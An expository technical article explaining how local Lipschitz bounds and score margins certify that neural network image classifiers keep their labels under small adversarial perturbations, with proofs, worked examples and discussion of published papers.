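# Local Lipschitz smoothness as the source of robustness in neural network classifiers

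## Scores, small perturbations and Lipschitz constants

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. It computes a number for each class and picks the class with the largest number. The classifier is robust if small changes to the input do not change the class it picks. Many accurate networks are not robust at all.

One explanation of why some networks are robust relies on the Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. The German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz wrote down a version of it in 1864 while studying Fourier series (Brau, Piras et al., 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). If a network's class scores change slowly around an image, and the winning score leads by enough, then no small change to the image can alter the label. The proof is short. It is harder to say whether slow change makes networks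 robust, tends to accompany robustness, or is just robustness described in other words.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly by altering the image so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. They called these altered inputs adversarial examples.

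The best-known picture of an adversarial example appeared a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. The classifier, GoogLeNet, had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the picture's caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. No value in the image changed by more than 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

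The noise looks random, but Goodfellow and colleagues calculated it. For each value in the image, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved every value by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy down to 0%. A classifier can therefore cope well with typical disturbances and still not be robust, because robustness depends on how it handles the worst one.

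### Scores and the decision boundary

To a network, an image is a list of numbers, x. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The score function f turns that list into one score per class, and the predicted label is the class with the largest score. Suppose that f gives a photograph 5.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and −0.2 for "lorry". The label is "cat", and the margin, meaning the winning score minus the runner-up's, is 1.3. (Some papers turn the rule round. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, pick the class with the smallest score, because their scores are distances to each class.)

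The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two leading scores tie. The classifier labels images "cat" on one side and "dog" on the other. The distance from an image to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change that alters its label. This distance is measured in the space of images, whereas the margin is measured in the space of scores, and much of what follows is about converting one into the other.

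### What counts as a small change

The size of a perturbation is usually measured with a norm, a rule for turning a list of changes into a single length. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value.

Most experiments on images fix an allowance, ε, and the most common choice is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. An 8-bit file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. An allowance of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore lets every colour value of every pixel change by up to eight levels at once. If all 3,072 values of a small image change by the full allowance, the ℓ2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The same ℓ∞ allowance permits a greater ℓ2 length on larger images, because they have more values. *Targeted perturbations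 reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) converts an ℓ∞ allowance of 3/255 on a 224-by-224 colour image into an ℓ2 length of roughly 5 (4.6 to one decimal place).

A perturbation of 8/255 can fairly be called small but not invisible, although people disagree somewhat about whether it is small. It is the headline setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls this setting unrealistically strong because even simple detectors spot the altered images almost every time. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) gives more support for calling it small. It applied the same limit to images for models that take both pictures and text, and scored the results on LPIPS, a measure of how different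 two pictures look. The altered images scored 0.067 on average, compared with 0.074 for trimming two pixels and resizing, and 0.006 for saving the picture again as a high-quality JPEG. A careful viewer could see the change on a minority of images.

### Robustness, attacks and certificates

A classifier is robust at x with radius ε if it gives every input within distance ε of x the same label as x. This definition does not depend on the correct label, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" is robust at every image and every radius, even though it is correct only for images of cats. Brau and colleagues note that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, a proof of robustness there guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

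Robust accuracy, which Yang and colleagues call astuteness, is the share of inputs for which the classifier gives the correct label everywhere in the ball of radius ε around the input. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as ε grows.

Nobody can check every point in a ball one by one, and for ReLU networks the exact question is NP-complete, which in practice rules out large ones. (ReLU networks are the common kind whose units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged.) Researchers therefore approach the distance to the decision boundary from both sides:

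- An attack is a search for a small change that alters the label. If it finds one of size 0.8, the boundary is at most 0.8 away, because the straight line from the original to the altered image has to cross it somewhere. A success gives an upper bound. A failure proves nothing, since a better search might have succeeded.
- A certificate is a radius within which someone has proved that the label does not change. A certificate of 0.3 puts the boundary at least 0.3 away, so it is a lower bound.

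In this example the true distance lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that any successful attack gives an upper bound, but a lower bound is hard to obtain.

The same upper and lower bounds apply to a whole test set. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and 60 of those 90 are truly robust at ε. An attack succeeds on 25 of the 30 fragile ones, so accuracy under attack is 65%. A proof method certifies 45 of the 60 robust ones, so certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both correct and certified at ε, is 45%. The robust accuracy of 60% lies between these two figures, which are the only ones available in a real experiment.

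The gap between a network's accuracy under a particular attack and its true robust accuracy has misled people. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) ran several attacks on the same networks and correctly reported the results as upper bounds on robust accuracy. For one MNIST network, the bounds from an established attack and the paper's own attack differed by more than 22%. *RobustBench* (2020) cites error-prone evaluation of this sort as a reason for a standard benchmark, and uses a fixed group of attacks instead of whichever one a defence's inventors happened to try. The result is still an upper bound, though a tighter one.

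### Lipschitz constants

Certificates need some fact that covers every point in a ball at once, and a limit on how fast the scores change is such a fact. Take two inputs, divide the difference between their scores by the distance between them, and the result is the average slope from one to the other. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest such ratio over all pairs of inputs. (Where no single pair attains the largest value, it is the limit that the ratios approach.)

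The local Lipschitz constant at x is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input within a neighbourhood of x, and it has two versions. Yang and colleagues compare x with every point within a stated radius r, for each class score separately. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) also measures from the original input. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, take the largest ratio between any two points in the region. Over the same region, allowing any two points never gives a smaller constant than measuring from x, and often gives a larger one.

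A function of one variable shows how much this matters. The sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape and is steepest at t = 0, where its slope is 1/4. That makes its global Lipschitz constant 1/4, although Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, found it reported as 1 in earlier work. Out at t = 4 the curve is nearly flat:

| Region around t = 4 | Largest ratio from t = 4 | Largest ratio between any two points |
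|---|---|---|
| Radius 1 (3 to 5) | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Radius 2 (2 to 6) | 0.051 | 0.105 |
| Radius 4 (0 to 8) | 0.121 | 0.250 |
| Whole line | 0.145 | 0.250 |

At radius 1, the local constant is five to nine times smaller than the global one, depending on the version. By radius 4, the local constant is no longer smaller if both points can vary. A local Lipschitz constant therefore means little unless its radius is given.

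The sigmoid also shows why the condition has to apply to scores rather than labels. Let σ(t) be the score for class 1 and 1 − σ(t) the score for class 0. The scores are equal at t = 0, the decision boundary. Between t = −0.001 and t = 0.001 the label jumps from 0 to 1, so the ratio of label change to input change is 500. If the points are a thousand times closer, the ratio is 500,000, and no constant bounds it as the distance shrinks. The score for class 1 changes at a rate of about 0.25 between these points, however close they are. Brau and colleagues give the general argument that every Lipschitz function is continuous but a label jumps at the boundary, so only a classifier that always gives the same label is Lipschitz in the strict sense. The term "Lipschitz classifier" therefore refers to a classifier whose score function is Lipschitz.

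In a ball that does not reach the decision boundary, the label's local Lipschitz constant is zero because the label does not change there. This only restates the definition of robustness, so any useful explanation must come from the scores.

### Slopes in many dimensions

Each entry in the right-hand column of the table is the steepest slope in the region. This holds for any differentiable function of one variable, because the average slope between two points always equals the actual slope somewhere between them. With thousands of inputs, the gradient, which lists the slope in each input direction, replaces the single slope, and we have to choose how to measure its length.

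How to measure the gradient's length depends on how changes to the input are measured. A linear score, w·x, multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Under an ℓ∞ allowance of ε, the most damaging change moves every value by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of w. Under an ℓ2 allowance, the largest possible rise is ε times the ℓ2 norm of w. In general, the gradient's length should be measured in the dual norm, which for w is the largest value of w·δ over all changes δ of size at most 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

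How far a small change can move a score depends heavily on the norm used to measure the change. If a linear score gives each of 3,072 inputs a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can move the score by 0.96, but an ℓ2 change of 8/255 can move it by only 0.017. With the ℓ∞ size fixed, the effect on a linear score can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation of adversarial examples on this effect.

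Weng and colleagues state that if a score is differentiable with a continuous gradient, the largest dual norm of its gradient over a convex region, such as a ball, works as the Lipschitz constant between any two points in that region. The scores of ReLU networks have kinks where no gradient exists. At a kink, Jordan and Dimakis use the gradients at nearby points, together with all the averages of them, and prove that the rule still holds in this form. They also warn that software can compute gradients incorrectly. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the programming library PyTorch computes its slope at zero as 2.

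Szegedy and colleagues had already observed in 2013 that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant rules out adversarial examples if it is small relative to the margin, but that a large bound does not show that any exist. The bound may be loose, or the scores may change steeply only far from the image in question.

### Two meanings of "smooth"

Papers on robustness often use "smooth" to describe all this. In *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) admit that the word is a vague catch-all. They mostly use it to mean that outputs change slowly as inputs change, which they make precise with the Lipschitz condition.

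In optimisation, "smooth" usually means something else. *Convex Optimization* (2014) calls a function β-smooth if its gradient is Lipschitz with constant β, which limits how fast the slope can change but not how steep the function can be. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, states the condition as an upper bound on the second derivatives and adds a footnote to distinguish it from "smooth" in the sense of "infinitely differentiable".

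A function can be smooth in one sense and not in the other. The function 1000x has a constant slope, so it is perfectly smooth in the optimiser's sense, but its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of only 1, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so no finite β bounds how fast the slope changes. ReLU networks, like |x|, have corners but can still change slowly. The linear score with 3,072 small weights is more like 1000x. It has no curvature, but its slope in the ℓ∞ norm is steep enough that a change of eight brightness levels can move it by almost a full point.

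## Why a large margin and a small slope keep the label fixed

Start with two classes and a single score f. The label is "cat" where f is positive and "dog" where f is negative, and the decision boundary is the set of points where f is zero. (Subtracting the dog score from the cat score turns the earlier setup into this one, so |f(x)| is the margin.) Let L be the local Lipschitz constant of f at x, out to a radius R. The proof takes two lines:

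1. A change δ no larger than R moves the score by at most L‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change.
2. If ‖δ‖ is also smaller than |f(x)|/L, the score moves by less than |f(x)|. It cannot reach zero, so the label stays the same.

The label therefore stays the same under every perturbation smaller than min(R, |f(x)|/L), where f(x) is the score and L is its Lipschitz constant within radius R of x. If the score is 2 and L is 5 within a radius of 1, this bound is 0.4.

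For a linear score with no limit on R, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary, because the slope is the same everywhere and in one direction the score falls at the full rate all the way to zero. A deep network's score is nonlinear and may be steepest far from the shortest path to the boundary, so the formula gives only a lower bound on the distance, which can be very loose.

### Many classes and the factor of two

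With more classes, let c be the winning class at x and m the margin, and suppose that each score has local constant L out to radius R. After a change δ, the winner's score is at least f_c(x) − L‖δ‖, and the score of any rival j is at most f_j(x) + L‖δ‖. Subtracting one from the other gives

f_c(x + δ) − f_j(x + δ) ≥ m − 2L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is smaller than m/(2L), so the label stays the same for every perturbation with norm smaller than min(R, m/(2L)). The factor of 2 appears because the winning score can fall while the rival score rises, each at a rate of up to L. Both steps compare x with x + δ, so the proof needs only the version of the local constant that bounds changes from x.

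Suppose the scores are 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5, with L = 4 and R = 0.5. The margin m is 2, and the certified radius is m/(2L) = 0.25, since this is smaller than R. After a perturbation of size 0.2, the top score is at least 2.2 and the runner-up is at most 1.8, so the label stays the same. If R is only 0.1, the certified radius falls to 0.1. The margin would allow a larger radius, but the bound L is guaranteed only within R, and the scores could change sharply beyond it.

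*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) gives the bound as m/(2L) and credits it to Weng and colleagues. Yang and colleagues prove the special case in which L = 1/r and every other class's score trails the top class's by at least 2, which makes the radius exactly r.

The factor of 2 sometimes makes the certified radius m/2L much smaller than necessary, because scores often rise and fall together. For example, the scores 100x + 1 and 100x each have a slope of 100, so m/2L is 1/200, but the first score is always larger by 1 and the label never changes. Bounding the slope of each difference f_c − f_j directly avoids this problem. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes certificates of this kind, with a separate constant L_cj for each pair of classes. The factor of 2 then drops out, and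 the radius is the smallest value of (f_c(x) − f_j(x))/L_cj over the other classes j.

### When L bounds all the scores together

Many papers measure the change in the whole list of scores with an ℓp norm and use one constant L, defined by ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_p ≤ L‖δ‖. The radius is then m/(2^(1/q) L), where the dual exponent q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Luo and colleagues prove this with Hölder's inequality, which limits a dot product by the product of two dual norms. The change in the winner's lead over rival j is the dot product of the score changes with a list that has 1 for the winner, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere. The ℓq length of that list is (1 + 1)^(1/q), or 2^(1/q). For the example above, with a margin of 2 and L = 4, the radius depends on the norm as follows:

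| Norm for the scores | q | 2^(1/q) | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ∞ | 1 | 0.50 |
| ℓ2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |

The factor depends on how far the two scores can move in total. Under ℓ∞, each score can move by the full L‖δ‖, as if every score had its own constant L. Under ℓ1, the absolute changes add up to at most L‖δ‖, so the more the top score falls, the less the rival score can rise. Under ℓ2, the margin shrinks most when the top score falls and the rival score rises by the same amount, L‖δ‖/√2.

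The larger radii in the table require a stronger assumption, because L = 4 is a stronger condition under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞. If three scores each have a constant of 4, their joint ℓ2 constant could be as high as 4√3, or about 6.9. The ℓ2 formula would then give a radius of 0.20, which is smaller than the 0.25 from the ℓ∞ formula. It is hard to use a quoted Lipschitz constant without knowing which of these conventions it follows.

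### Ties at exactly the stated radius

At a perturbation of size exactly m/(2L), the proof guarantees only that the original class scores at least as high as every other class, so a tie is possible. For example, if two classes have scores 1 − t and t − 1, then at t = 0 the margin m is 2 and the slope bound L is 1, which gives a radius of 1. At t = 1 both scores are zero, and the label depends on how the software breaks ties.

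The published statements are a little careless about perturbations of exactly the stated radius. The theorem in the tutorial by Brau and colleagues includes them, and so does the lemma in Yang and colleagues. Luo and colleagues exclude them in their theorem but include them in the last line of their proof. Two easy changes would fix this. One is to define robustness using only perturbations strictly smaller than ε, as Leino (2023) does in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*. The other is to keep perturbations of size ε and require m to be strictly greater than 2Lε.

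Real margins almost never equal the threshold exactly, so experimental results are unlikely to depend on this case. The problem also doesn't arise when R is the smaller of the two numbers. In the example with R = 0.1, the top class still leads by at least 2 − 2 × 4 × 0.1 = 1.2 at the edge of the ball.

### How far out to measure the slope

Choosing a small R keeps L small, but the certificate cannot exceed R. With a larger R, the ball may include steep regions that increase L even though they are unrelated to the nearest boundary.

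The sigmoid example shows both effects. With scores σ(t) and 1 − σ(t), the boundary is at t = 0, so an input at t = 4 is 4 away from it. The margin at t = 4 is 0.964. Putting the local constants from the earlier table into the formula gives these certificates:

| Region around t = 4 | L measured from t = 4 | L between any two points |
|---|---|---|
| Radius 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Radius 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Radius 4 | 4 | 1.9 |
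| Whole line | 3.3 | 1.9 |

Measured from the input with R = 4, the local constant gives the true distance to the boundary. If it is measured over the whole line, the steep stretch beyond the boundary raises the constant, and the certified distance drops to 3.3. The two-point version does worse because it uses the steepest slope anywhere in the region, even though the score falls much more slowly over most of the way to the boundary. With the best choice of R, it certifies about 2.8.

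### Only the ratio of margin to slope matters

Multiplying all three scores in the worked example by ten makes them 30, 10 and 5, and raises the margin to 20 and the local constant to 40. The radius is 20/80, which is still 0.25. It must stay the same because multiplying every score by the same positive number never changes which is largest, and so doesn't move the boundary.

Multiplying the scores changes the network's confidence, which is usually calculated with the softmax function. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The winner gets 82% with the original scores and about 99.9999998% with the multiplied scores. Confidence can therefore rise to almost 100% without the network becoming any more or less robust.

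Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing the scores of any network with a global Lipschitz constant L by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same labels, accuracy and weaknesses. A cap on the slope therefore does not limit the shape of the boundary. As an illustration, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with randomly assigned labels. They also fitted one to the jagged outline of a Koch snowflake.

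Some methods divide the scores by a number called the temperature before computing the training loss. *LiST* (2026) drops the temperature as a separate setting because dividing the scores by it is the same as dividing L by it.

Training can also increase both the margin and the slope. Béthune and colleagues prove that if a network's cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers, approaches zero on the training data, its Lipschitz constant must grow without limit. This is because the scores at two differently labelled images must move ever further apart, while the distance between the images stays fixed. In their experiment on MNIST, the spectral norm of the weights, which measures how much a layer can stretch its input, grew fivefold over 25 passes through the training data, while accuracy on held-out images stayed around 99%. The margins can grow along with the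 slope, so a growing slope does not by itself show that a network has become more fragile.

A smaller Lipschitz constant enlarges the m/2L bound only if the margin does not shrink in proportion. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* uses this bound to make the common inference that training for a small Lipschitz constant should improve robustness. On CIFAR-10, its regularised network had an estimated constant of 1.32, compared with 13.70 for an undefended one. If the margins stayed the same, the certificates would be about ten times larger. But dividing the undefended network's outputs by ten would lower its constant almost as much without moving the decision boundary, so the margins have to be reported alongside the constants.

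### A large margin or a small slope on its own

Brau and colleagues compare two networks around one CIFAR-10 photograph, measuring distance in the ℓ2 norm. One is an ordinary ResNet-56, an image classifier with 56 layers, and the other is 1-Lipschitz.

The ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the photograph, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average drop of roughly 146 per unit of distance. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certificate of about 0.24. Since its margin can fall by at most √2 per unit of distance, its margin at the photograph must be about 0.34. This is about a thirtieth of the ResNet's margin, but the 1-Lipschitz network's boundary is more than three times as far away.

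Brau and colleagues found the 0.07 by moving in one direction, so it is an upper bound on the ResNet's distance to the boundary. The comparison is still fair because the 0.24 is a lower bound for the other network, so the actual gap is at least as large as the reported one. Both figures come from one photograph that the tutorial uses as an illustration, so they do not show how often the two kinds of network differ this much. Both distances are also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading a change of 0.24 evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves each by about one brightness level out of 255.

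A small slope alone does not keep the label fixed either. The score 0.001x is almost flat, but an input at x = 0.01 is only 0.01 from the boundary. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without attention to its margins may produce certificates that are correct but too close to zero to be useful. Training methods for such networks therefore reward large margins explicitly.

### A robust classifier can have a steep score

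The argument so far runs in one direction, from a good ratio of margin to slope to robustness. The converse fails. Consider the score

f(x) = 5 + 4 sin(100x).

A classifier whose score oscillates between 1 and 9 is robust at every radius, because the score never changes sign and every input gets the same label. In this example, the score's slope reaches a maximum of 400, and the score at x = 0 is 5. Dividing the score by the maximum slope gives a certificate of 5/400, or 0.0125. A local Lipschitz constant does not improve this certificate, because the ratio of score change to input change approaches 400 in every neighbourhood of zero. With the global constant, no input gets a certificate larger than 9/400, or 0.0225, although the true distance to the boundary is infinite.

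*Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses this gap between sufficient and necessary conditions to challenge a common argument. The argument infers a large global Lipschitz constant from large layer weights, then a large local constant near the data, and then a changed label. The paper proves that the first step can fail, because a network with layers of any size can have a Lipschitz constant of zero. For example, ReLU(−1000 × ReLU(x)) is zero for every x. The later steps can also fail, because a score may be steep only far from the data or, like the sine score, steep everywhere without ever crossing zero. The paper also proves that a robust classifier's Lipschitz constant can be arbitrarily large.

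Rescaling the sine score does not improve its certificate, because it does not change the ratio of margin to slope. The constant score 1 gives every input the same label as the sine score does, but its slope is zero, so its certificate is unlimited.

### The signed distance to the boundary

The same repair works for every binary classifier that has a boundary. The new score s(x) is the signed distance function, which equals d(x) on the "cat" side and −d(x) on the "dog" side, where d(x) is the distance from x to the decision boundary. *The Signed Distance Function* proposed it as a tool for binary classification, in place of a function that is 1 on one side and −1 on the other. Away from the boundary, the new score gives the same labels as the old one.

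The signed distance is always 1-Lipschitz. Béthune and colleagues and Leino both prove this, and the argument has two cases:

- If x and y are on the same side, let a be the boundary point nearest to y. The distance from x to the boundary is at most the distance from x to a, which is at most ‖x − y‖ + d(y). So d(x) exceeds d(y) by at most ‖x − y‖, and the same holds with x and y swapped.
- If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point a. Then d(x) + d(y) is at most ‖x − a‖ + ‖a − y‖, which is exactly ‖x − y‖.

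In both cases s changes by no more than the input does. With L = 1, the binary certificate at x is |s(x)|, which equals d(x), the true distance to the boundary.

Two scores can define the same classifier but give very different certificates. The score x(5 + 4 sin(100x)) always has the same sign as x, because the factor in brackets is positive, so the decision boundary is at zero. At x = 1 the score is about 3.0 and the slope about 348, so the certified radius, which is the score divided by the largest nearby slope, cannot exceed 0.009. The signed distance to the boundary is x, which gives the same labels and has a slope of 1 everywhere, so its certified radius at x = 1 is the full distance of 1.

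Leino extends the result to many classes by giving the predicted class a score of d(x) and every other class a score of zero. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the margin is d(x), so the m/2L formula would certify only half the true distance. Leino instead bounds the differences between scores, shows that these are also 1-Lipschitz, and so certifies the full distance. Lipschitz certification is therefore complete in the sense that, for every decision boundary, some score exists for which it certifies exactly the robust points.

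The score d(x) is hard to compute because it is the distance from x to the decision boundary, which certificates were supposed to avoid computing. A network can be trained to approximate a signed distance, but Leino shows that the usual kinds of network cannot always match it exactly. Their scores are piecewise linear, as in a ReLU network, which means they are made of flat pieces joined at creases. The points at a fixed ℓ2 distance from a corner of the boundary lie on a curve, and no finite number of flat pieces can match a curve exactly.

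The score max(x₁, x₂) is 1-Lipschitz, and its decision boundary, where the larger input is zero, has a right-angled corner at the origin. The point (0.4, 0.4) has a score of 0.4, which guarantees a fixed label only within a distance of 0.4. The nearest boundary point is the corner, 0.57 away, so the point is robust at ε = 0.5 even though its score is too small to certify this.

The loss gets worse in higher dimensions. Leino considers the cube of side ε that sits against such a corner, where this kind of score certifies nothing. In two dimensions, about 79% of the cube is within ε of the boundary, so most of the refusals to certify are correct. By Leino's formula, the share falls to about 0.25% in ten dimensions, so nearly all the refusals are mistakes. Using the exact local Lipschitz constant does not close the gap for piecewise-linear networks either.

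A larger network can approximate the curve with many small pieces. In Leino's two-dimensional experiment, two hidden units were enough to draw a boundary that kept every data point robust. But a trained network with 20 hidden units still failed to certify some of the points, and it took 200 to certify almost all of them. Leino is cautious about extrapolating from this toy problem, but it suggests that some of the difficulty in certifying real networks comes from the score they compute and not from the boundary they draw.

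### Robustness belongs to the boundary

A classifier's robustness depends on its labels, which depend only on where the decision boundary lies. Infinitely many score functions produce the same boundary, and replacing one with another can change the slope by any factor without changing the robustness. It is therefore difficult to call smoothness the source of robustness without further explanation.

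*The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that Lipschitz constants cannot yield statements about a classifier's robustness, because labels jump at the boundary. Labels do jump, but the claim is too strong, because the proofs above derive such statements from a score's slope and margin. The paper instead works with the distance to the boundary, which is itself 1-Lipschitz.

A binary classifier keeps its label at an input under all perturbations smaller than ε exactly when some 1-Lipschitz score with the same labels has absolute value at least ε there. The two-line proof shows that such a score keeps the label fixed. Conversely, if the label is fixed, the signed distance to the decision boundary is such a score. If the claim means only that "every robust classifier has a smooth score behind it", it is therefore a tautology. It holds however the classifier came about, so it doesn't explain why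 some networks are robust and others are not.

Two other interpretations are more interesting because they could be false. One is about the scores that trained networks compute. These might resemble the signed distance, or they might resemble the sine score, which is both steep and robust, and we can only find out by measuring them.

The limit on the slope can also be read as a constraint on training. If a training method keeps the slope L small and still achieves a margin above 2Lε on an image, the boundary cannot be within ε of that image. The limit then rules out boundaries that the network might otherwise have learned, but only in combination with the margin. If a study reports only slopes, readers cannot tell whether a network's boundary has moved away or its scores have merely shrunk.

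## The first certificate from a local slope bound

Computing a certificate for a real network from the proof requires an upper bound on the slope of the network's scores throughout a ball around the input, including at points nobody has checked. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, found such bounds for small networks and computed a certificate for each test image. They call their guarantees the first for individual inputs, and one of the paper's reviewers at NIPS (2017) also knew of no earlier ones.

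Parts of the argument were older. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) had already added up a network's gradient along the line between two inputs to limit how far the network can stretch distances, with the aim of bounding errors on unseen data. Also at NIPS 2017, Peck, Roels and colleagues derived other bounds for neural networks in *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations*. A reviewer complained that attacks on those networks needed perturbations several orders of magnitude larger than the bounds.

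### The theorem and its proof

Let c be the winning class at x, and let g_j = f_c − f_j be its lead over a rival class j. The smallest of these leads is the margin. For a radius R, let G_j(R) be the largest norm that the gradient of g_j reaches anywhere in the ball of radius R around x, measured in the dual norm. Hein and Andriushchenko call this the local cross-Lipschitz constant, because it belongs to a difference between two scores. Their Theorem 2.1 applies to scores with continuous gradients. It guarantees that the label stays the same for every perturbation of size at most

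α = max over R > 0 of min{ R, min over j ≠ c of g_j(x)/G_j(R) }.

The proof follows the lead along the straight line from x to x + δ:

1. The total change in the lead is the sum of its small changes along the way, so g_j(x + δ) = g_j(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇g_j(x + tδ)·δ dt.
2. By Hölder's inequality, the dot product inside the integral is never larger in size than ‖∇g_j(x + tδ)‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.
3. If δ is no larger than R, the whole line lies inside the ball, so the gradient's norm never exceeds G_j(R) and the lead falls by at most G_j(R)‖δ‖_p.
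4. Class j can therefore catch up only if ‖δ‖_p is at least g_j(x)/G_j(R). The rival with the smallest such ratio sets the limit, and R caps it.

This is the pairwise certificate from the previous section, with the largest gradient norm in the ball as the Lipschitz constant. It has the same small flaw, since a tie is possible at exactly α. Writing it with gradients helps because a network's gradient has an explicit formula, which one can try to bound.

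As in the sigmoid example, step 3 usually loosens the certificate most, since it replaces the average slope along one line with the steepest slope in the ball.

### Choosing the ball

Every R gives a valid certificate, so the theorem takes the largest. A larger ball allows a larger radius but may include steeper points. Suppose the lead is 2 and the steepest slope within R is 2 + 4R. At R = 0.25, the ratio of lead to slope is 0.67, but the certificate cannot exceed R, so it is 0.25. At R = 1, the ratio limits the certificate to 0.33. The best choice is R = 0.5, where the slope is 4 and the certificate is 0.5.

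Hein and Andriushchenko find this crossing point by binary search, repeatedly halving the range of R that could contain it. (They write that their bound on the slope decreases with R, which is a slip. The slope bound increases, and the ratio decreases.)

### An exact answer for linear classifiers

Suppose a classifier has two inputs and two linear scores, f₁ = 5x₁ + 2x₂ and f₂ = 2x₁ − 2x₂. At the point (1, 1) the scores are 7 and 0, so class 1 leads by 7. The difference between the scores is 3x₁ + 4x₂, whose gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. The gradient's ℓ2 norm is 5, so the certificate is 7/5, or 1.4.

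No larger certificate is possible, as with any linear score. Moving 1.4 units directly against the gradient leads to (0.16, −0.12), where both scores are 0.56, so steps 2 and 3 introduce no slack here. The same holds in other norms. For ℓ∞ changes, the dual norm of (3, 4) is 7, so the certificate is 1, and lowering both inputs by 1 produces a tie at (0, 0). *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives the general proof.

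The example also shows why it helps to bound the difference between the scores instead of each score separately. The two scores' gradients, (5, 2) and (2, −2), have ℓ2 norms of about 5.39 and 2.83. Adding these norms would reduce the certificate to 7/8.21, or about 0.85, even though no single direction changes both scores at their full rates.

Another reason to use differences with trained networks is that the cross-entropy loss depends only on the differences between scores. It therefore does not penalize a steep component that all the scores share, like the 100x in the earlier example.

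If the inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1, the tie at (0.16, −0.12) is not a valid image. The nearest valid tie is at (0, 0), which is 1.41 away. The certificate of 1.4 is still correct but slightly smaller than it could be. Hein and Andriushchenko designed their attack to stay within these pixel limits so that it always produces valid images.

### Bounding the gradient of a small network

For a deep network, finding the steepest gradient in a ball is generally intractable. Hein and Andriushchenko instead bounded it from above for networks with one hidden layer, using the ℓ2 norm. Hidden unit r applies an activation function σ to the dot product of the input and a weight vector u_r. Each class score is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs.

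Let a_r be the winner's weight on unit r minus the rival's. The gradient of the lead at a point y is the sum of a_r σ′(u_r·y) u_r over all the units. Its squared length is a sum over pairs of units r and m, in which each pair contributes

a_r a_m (u_r·u_m) σ′(u_r·y) σ′(u_m·y).

Only the two σ′ factors depend on y. Within distance R of x, the input to unit r stays between u_r·x − R‖u_r‖ and u_r·x + R‖u_r‖. If σ′ never decreases, it is smallest at the lower end of this range and largest at the upper end. The bound evaluates σ′ at the upper ends for pairs whose fixed part, a_r a_m (u_r·u_m), is positive, and at the lower ends for pairs where it is negative. The square root of the total is then at least as large as the largest gradient norm in the ball.

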